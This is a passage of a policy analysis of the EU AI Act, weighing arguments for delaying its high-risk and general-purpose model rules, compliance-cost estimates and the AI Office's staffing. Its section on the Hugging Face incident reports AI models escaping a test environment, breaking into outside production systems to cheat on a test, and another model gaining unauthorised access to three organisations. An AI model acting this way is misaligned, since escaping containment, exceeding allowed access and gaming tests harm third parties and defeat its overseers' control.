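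The case for postponing the high-risk rules is better. In October 2025, Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked about companies without standards, "If they can't comply, what's the point?", according to Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Olsen added that it was the EU's own fault if it was not ready. This is industry's best reply to the charge that it only wanted weaker rules. Without standards, a small company must either guess what the law requires and risk an expensive mistake, or hold back its product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance therefore argued that a delay would strengthen the Act, and asked for the rules to start no earlier than August 2027 and at least six months after the support was ready.

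How long a delay the missing standards justified depends on how much time companies need after the standards are published. If the last standards had arrived in December 2026, the earliest date DIGITALEUROPE expected, the Alliance's six months would have ended in June 2027, so its minimum delay of 12 months would have applied. DIGITALEUROPE's 12 months would have ended in December 2027, the date in the final law. The 16 months that lawmakers granted for Annex III are therefore at the generous end of what the argument supports, and the letter's 24 months would have been justified only if the standards had slipped further.

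The EDRi letter of 9 July 2025 opposed any delay. Its signatories were 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the consumer federation BEUC, and nine individual experts. They saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. They also feared that a technical postponement would grow into a rewrite of the law, and pointed to the first omnibus, which began as simplification but weakened the EU's sustainability rules. They had reason to worry, since the industry's July letter openly asked for time to simplify the Act.

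The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights organisation, raised a different objection after a round table with regulators and governments on 22 September 2025. Stieffatre reports that it described a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause leads member states to put off appointing their authorities, and the missing authorities then become a reason for a pause. Some of the governments present supported suspending the high-risk duties but wanted any pause to be limited. The next day 31 organisations made the same point in a letter, EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025). They wrote that national preparations had stalled for fear that a delay or amendment would waste the effort, according to the copy on the site of epicenter.works, an Austrian digital-rights group.

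Later figures fit this account. Member states were supposed to name a single contact point for market supervision by 2 August 2025, but only eight had notified one by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Talk of delay cannot be the whole explanation, because Poland made its proposal only two months before the deadline, when governments that were on schedule would have been nearly finished.

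A delay also leaves people without the Act's protections for longer. Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* names biometric identification and AI in schools as areas where people will lack timely protection. For example, if software scores a pupil's exam in the summer of 2027, the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight will not apply, as they would have under the original timetable. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but they do not require a provider to test and document its system in the same way.

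Instead of postponing the high-risk rules, the EU could have had the Commission write its own common specifications where standards were missing, or kept the dates and delayed only the fines, as it did for GPAI models. Leniency would have been harder to arrange for high-risk systems, because 27 sets of national authorities would have had to apply it consistently. A fixed postponement was simpler, but it left the underlying difficulties in place. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

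### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows what a two-year pause would have meant for GPAI models. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and the other was a more capable unreleased model, according to Aaj News' *OpenAI explains how AI models breached Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had switched off some safety restrictions to see how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then entered Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test.

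GPT-5.6 Sol came out after August 2025, so OpenAI's duties as its provider applied from the day of release. Because the model almost certainly exceeds the systemic-risk threshold, these included the extra duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. If the EU had delayed these duties until August 2027, OpenAI would have had none of them before then, and the Commission would have had no such duties to enforce in August 2026.

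The duties neither prevented the incident nor gave the EU early warning, but they made a difference afterwards. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 reports. The AI Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Had the duties been paused, the Office would have had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

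Lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers such cases, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. An incident involving only an unreleased model in internal tests would be a harder case, because the GPAI duties depend on a model being on the market.

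The Act also leaves unclear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* raised this problem in September 2026, when the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident, RubyGems. Lawmakers also wrote the Act before the wide use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Industry's complaint about unclear rules still had some merit a year after the GPAI duties began. Guidance on when to report would address part of that complaint without suspending the duty.

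### Whether the AI Office was ready

Critics could also question whether the regulator was ready. In September 2025, a month after the GPAI duties began, the AI Office had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. Transformer blamed low pay relative to industry, slow procedures and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. The UK's AI Security Institute employed about 250 people, though it has no comparable law to enforce.

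By August 2026 the Office had a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. Staffing remained thin. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models when the enforcement powers took effect. Henna Virkkunen had told Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 staff, out of over 140 in the whole Office, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined total of 71 for the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had said these two units needed at least 200.

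Such a small staff will probably struggle to check the work of several large developers at once, so enforcement may be slow or uneven. That is a reason to hire more people and, at most, to begin enforcement gently, but it does not stop a company from documenting its model or reporting an incident. The Office also had a year to recruit between the start of the duties and the start of its powers, and more time alone would not have removed the limits on pay and nationality that slowed its hiring.

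## The argument that the rules harm competitiveness and innovation

The signatories of the July letter also warned that EU regulation was holding back European AI companies and the industries that want to use AI. This objection would remain even if every standard and guideline had arrived on time. It justifies a delay only if complying is expensive and burdens European companies more than their rivals. The expense must also be large enough to reduce investment in AI, or its development or use, and a later start must prevent that reduction. Most of the published evidence concerns the cost of complying, and nearly all of it is about high-risk systems.

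### Where the cost figures come from

During the omnibus negotiations, the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a forum for the heads of large companies, and other industry groups told lawmakers that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could face initial costs of up to €319,000 and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. Their letter, *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, also gave a figure of €600,000 for the initial costs, based on "further studies", and referred to "30–40% profit erosion".

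The groups attribute the €319,000 to the Commission's own analysis. The figure comes originally from a study that the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote for the European Commission in 2021, before the Act was final. They calculated the cost for a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the planned requirements on training data, records, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy would cost €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. The often quoted €29,300 per system comes from this calculation. They then subtracted the cost of work that companies would do anyway, which lowered the 2025 figure to about €18,600.

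The cost is much higher if a company has no quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The study estimates that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The €319,000 figure is near the top of that range and very probably refers to the same expense. A company that already has such procedures pays much less, and one with several AI products can spread the cost across them. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this expense out of the official impact assessment because they believed most AI makers already had a quality management system. That is plausible for a medical device manufacturer but doubtful for a start-up that writes recruitment software.

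The study may also underestimate some costs. It leaves out external legal fees and values staff time at €32 an hour, which is low for an AI engineer.

The €600,000 figure has a weaker basis. ERT's footnote cites *European AI Standards* by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), who interviewed 23 organisations about the coming standards for high-risk systems. The notes to *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads DIGITALEUROPE, break the sum down into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. In the interviews, these amounts came from different companies. Some AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, a medical technology company put certification above €200,000, and legal technology companies reported €200,000 to €300,000 a year in total. Adding these amounts treats the costs of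 several companies as those of one, probably counts staff twice, and presents yearly expenses as "initial" ones. Kilian and colleagues give a range of €100,000 to €300,000 a year, and write that such costs might seem reasonable for providers of high-risk systems.

The study also comes from organisations close to the July letter. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, which signed it, and Jäck works for the General Catalyst Institute. The investment firm General Catalyst leads the initiative behind the letter. Mistral and Langdock, two of the companies interviewed, signed as well. Kilian also runs a company that tests AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in compliance work. The interviews still have some value, since few outsiders have asked companies for figures. But the companies were estimating the cost of standards that did not yet exist, and they had a reason to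 estimate high.

The claim about profits appears to be older than the €600,000 figure. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, used the example of a company with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin, and gave a cost of "at least €400,000". That is 40% of the company's €1 million profit, and €319,000 would be 32%. The joint statement links €600,000 to the same range, but €600,000 would be 60%. An EU official told Tech Monitor that €400,000 was the maximum for a company building a quality management system from scratch, so Voss had presented a maximum as a minimum. Most of the cost is also a one-off, so it would not reduce profits every year.

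DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* puts the annual cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion and cites the 2021 study. But that figure is the study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025, and its estimate for the EU is €347 million to €726 million. The €31 billion in the title of Bonefeld-Dahl's article matches a five-year estimate that the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, published in 2021. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called that estimate grossly exaggerated. The estimate appeared to apply the 17% to all investment in AI, although CEPS expected only about a tenth of systems to be high-risk. It also left out the work companies already do.

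CCIA Europe's €3.4 trillion figure is the European Commission's projection of what AI could add to the EU economy by 2030. CCIA said a rushed start would put this gain at risk, but its press release does not estimate how much of the gain the Act would prevent, so the figure is not an estimate of the Act's cost.

### What the duties cost a model provider

None of these figures covers the duties of GPAI providers. The closest estimate is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. The analysis predates the final Act and estimates the cost of complying with a demanding draft by the European Parliament. It assumes that a provider would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a smaller model, and longer for larger ones. It also includes the cost of outside evaluations and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

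| Training computation | Total investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are small partly because the investment includes buying all the chips and paying half of OpenAI's 2022 staff for a year. A leaner developer that spent €5 million on a model of 10^24 FLOP would pay 16% on the same assumptions. Under the final Act, however, that developer would normally not have to evaluate systemic risks, because its model is well below the 10^25 threshold. The GPAI chapter also does not require a quality management system. The estimate omits some duties that the Act contains, such as the copyright policy, incident reporting and protection against theft. Despite these flaws, it suggests that the duties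 are a minor expense for the largest developers, but the cost for small ones remains uncertain.

### Who would bear the cost

The rules for general-purpose AI models give foreign developers no advantage within the EU, since an American or Chinese developer that sells there has the same duties as Mistral. A foreign developer can avoid those duties only by staying out of the EU, which would leave the market to developers that comply.

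Most signatories of the July letter are not GPAI providers and are unlikely to become providers by adapting someone else's model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that many EU businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own. Suppose an insurer takes a model trained with 10^24 operations and uses another 10^21, or 0.1% of the original computation, to adapt it to the language of its policies. The Commission's guidelines set the limit at a third of the original computation, or about 3.3 × 10^23 operations, so the insurer could use more than 300 times as much computation without becoming a provider.

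Companies that modify a model often don't know how much computation went into the original. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission's guidelines (2025) replace that limit with 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not, a third of the threshold for each category. The insurer is below both. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the limit now and that more may do so later. A company that exceeds it when modifying a systemic-risk model also takes on the heavier duties.

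Under these rules, writing a new prompt or giving a model documents to read at the time of use comes nowhere near the limit, because neither involves training. This addresses one of DIGITALEUROPE's main examples, a large carmaker's platform on which employees made more than 300 small AI applications a week. DIGITALEUROPE had warned that the Act could treat each application as a new model if it contained company data or altered prompts. Bonefeld-Dahl repeated the example in March 2026, eight months after the Commission published its guidelines.

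Industry has a stronger argument about the costs and uncertainty passed down the supply chain. The 2021 study assumed that developers would pass on costs until developers, deployers and end users each bore an equal share. For GPAI models, the amounts passed on are probably small, since a million euros divided among thousands of customers adds little to each customer's costs. Uncertainty is harder to spread across customers. Kilian and colleagues point out that a company building a high-risk system on another firm's model might try to transfer some of its duties to the model's provider. A small customer has little power to make OpenAI or Google agree.

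Large companies can also absorb the cost of compliance more easily. Julia Elf, co-founder of the health company Elfcare, told Sifted that bigger players could afford the legal staff and that the result would be "less innovation and more concentration". *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), by the European AI Forum, an association that signed the July letter, makes the same point. But even critics' estimates of the cost to a small company differ severalfold. The Forum's paper puts the cost of preparing a high-risk system at "tens of thousands of euros", while *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the interview study on the OECD's AI policy site, gives costs starting at about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized companies.

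Small companies are still at a disadvantage, because much of the work is the same for ten customers as for ten thousand. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is a precedent. DIGITALEUROPE, citing the Draghi report, says that its uneven application cost small technology firms 15% of their profits. A small American company selling in Europe has the same problem, but it can grow in the United States before dealing with EU rules, while a European start-up usually sells at home first and must deal with them from its first customers. Some health companies told Kilian and colleagues that conflicting rules already made the United States more attractive as a first market. For high-risk systems, the rules therefore probably put young European companies at some disadvantage. The same reasoning only weakly supports Mistral's case on GPAI models, because its largest competitors already sell in Europe.

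### Evidence of lost investment and products

Surveys provide little evidence about the Act's effects. In an October 2024 DIGITALEUROPE survey, 109 members reported that their legal and compliance costs in Europe had risen by 13% over five years. The question covered all laws, and none of the Act's duties applied at the time. Bonefeld-Dahl also writes that higher compliance costs could reduce investment in AI by 20%, but she gives no source for the number.

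Kilian and colleagues interviewed companies about the AI Act itself. Most of the smaller companies with high-risk systems said that compliance would make it harder for them to grow, and some transport companies were considering markets with lighter rules. The interviews took place before the high-risk rules applied, so these were expectations and plans, and the sample was too small and selective to represent European industry. The answers do show that these companies were worried, which matters in itself if it leads them to postpone projects.

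Individual projects offer more direct evidence. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production stopped at night because animals kept triggering the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, but gave up on it after looking at the Act's requirements. If the account is accurate, the law stopped a useful product. But the camera would have helped decide whether a machine keeps running when something approaches, and an error could injure a worker, so the case also illustrates why the Act requires testing. One of the listed obstacles, the data protection impact assessment, comes from the GDPR rather than the Act.

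The GDPR also contributed to the problems in other cases. In *The Executive Brief*, a consultancy abandons a tool for screening job applicants because it cannot be tested for bias without data on ethnicity, for which the GDPR requires consent. A health company cannot train its transcription software on enough patient conversations, although the AI Act does not class that software as high-risk. Delaying the AI Act would not have helped the health company and would have helped the consultancy only temporarily. Article 10(5) of the Act already allows providers to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to correct bias, but the European AI Forum wants that condition relaxed, which suggests that companies find the exception too narrow to rely on.

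Large developers have also kept products out of Europe and blamed regulation. In June 2024 Apple held back several AI features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models there because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Both decisions left European users and developers without those products. But they came more than a year before the GPAI duties began, so they are better evidence about the EU's digital laws as a whole than about the rules the July letter wanted to pause. A company in a dispute with regulators also has a reason to blame them in public.

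The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, a month after the GPAI duties took effect, so the duties evidently did not deter it. But one deal cannot show how much Mistral or its competitors would have raised without the Act, and ASML may have had strategic reasons that far outweighed the cost of compliance.

Some causes of Europe's weakness in AI predate the Act. Bonefeld-Dahl puts the EU's share of global AI investment at 7.5%. In a market analysis, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) cites a lack of capital for growing companies, the loss of skilled people to North America and Asia, and dependence on foreign suppliers for critical technology. It recommends heavy investment in computing and data infrastructure. DIGITALEUROPE also cites fragmented markets, although it considers complex regulation the main obstacle. Bonefeld-Dahl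 adds high energy prices. Regulation and a lack of capital can both hold companies back, since an extra €100,000 in costs hurts a start-up that is short of money more than a well-funded one. But if capital and computing power are the main constraints, postponing the Act would do little to close the gap.

Supporters of the Act expect it to help companies by building trust. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the EU's hope that legal certainty will promote innovation, but warns that immature standards could undermine this by making compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. Kilian and colleagues' interviews give this hope some support, which is notable given who funded them. Established health and legal technology companies thought regulation could strengthen trust in their market, and some defence companies, which the Act exempts, saw an advantage in following its standards anyway.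 Whether customers will buy more is still unknown. The Good Lobby (2026) doubts that the Act can deliver these benefits if its rules become too complicated to work as intended.

### What a delay changes

Postponing the rules for high-risk systems saves companies some money. By the 2021 study's figures, the 16 months that lawmakers granted for Annex III spare a company about €39,000 in running costs for one system, and another €95,000 if it would have had to maintain a new quality management system. The company still has to pay to set up the quality management system, but later. The bigger saving may come from having standards in place. Kilian and colleagues write that without them, companies would have to rely on costly expert opinions, so a delay that lasts until the standards are ready can make compliance permanently cheaper.

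For GPAI models, there is no similar saving to expect, because the Code of Practice came out before the duties began.

Industry itself doubted that a delay would be enough. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), Bonefeld-Dahl warned in February that rushing the omnibus through would secure a delay but "freeze unresolved problems for years". The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo reached a similar conclusion on Verfassungsblog in September 2026, after the law had taken effect. She believes that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and she objects to the postponement because it leaves most of that burden in place. She traces the difficulties to the Act's design. The same standards are supposed to suit hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that works for one may mean little to another. Products covered by several EU laws need assessments that fit together, but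 few of the bodies that carry them out are qualified for all of those laws.

She acknowledges that the omnibus changed more than dates. It allows one body to assess a product under both the AI Act and the relevant product law, and it creates an EU-wide sandbox with priority for smaller companies. She doubts that there will be enough qualified assessors, and notes that companies in a sandbox remain liable for any harm they cause. Her criticism of the systemic-risk threshold is less convincing. She writes that only a few frontier developers can judge with confidence whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but hardly any other developers train models large enough to need to make that judgment.

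Her main point is that uncertainty hurts the companies the campaign said it wanted to protect, because it favours those "with enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it". The extra months will help a start-up that does not know which assessments its product needs only if somebody settles the question in that time. Otherwise it will face the same doubt in December 2027, while competing with companies that could afford to prepare for every possible answer.
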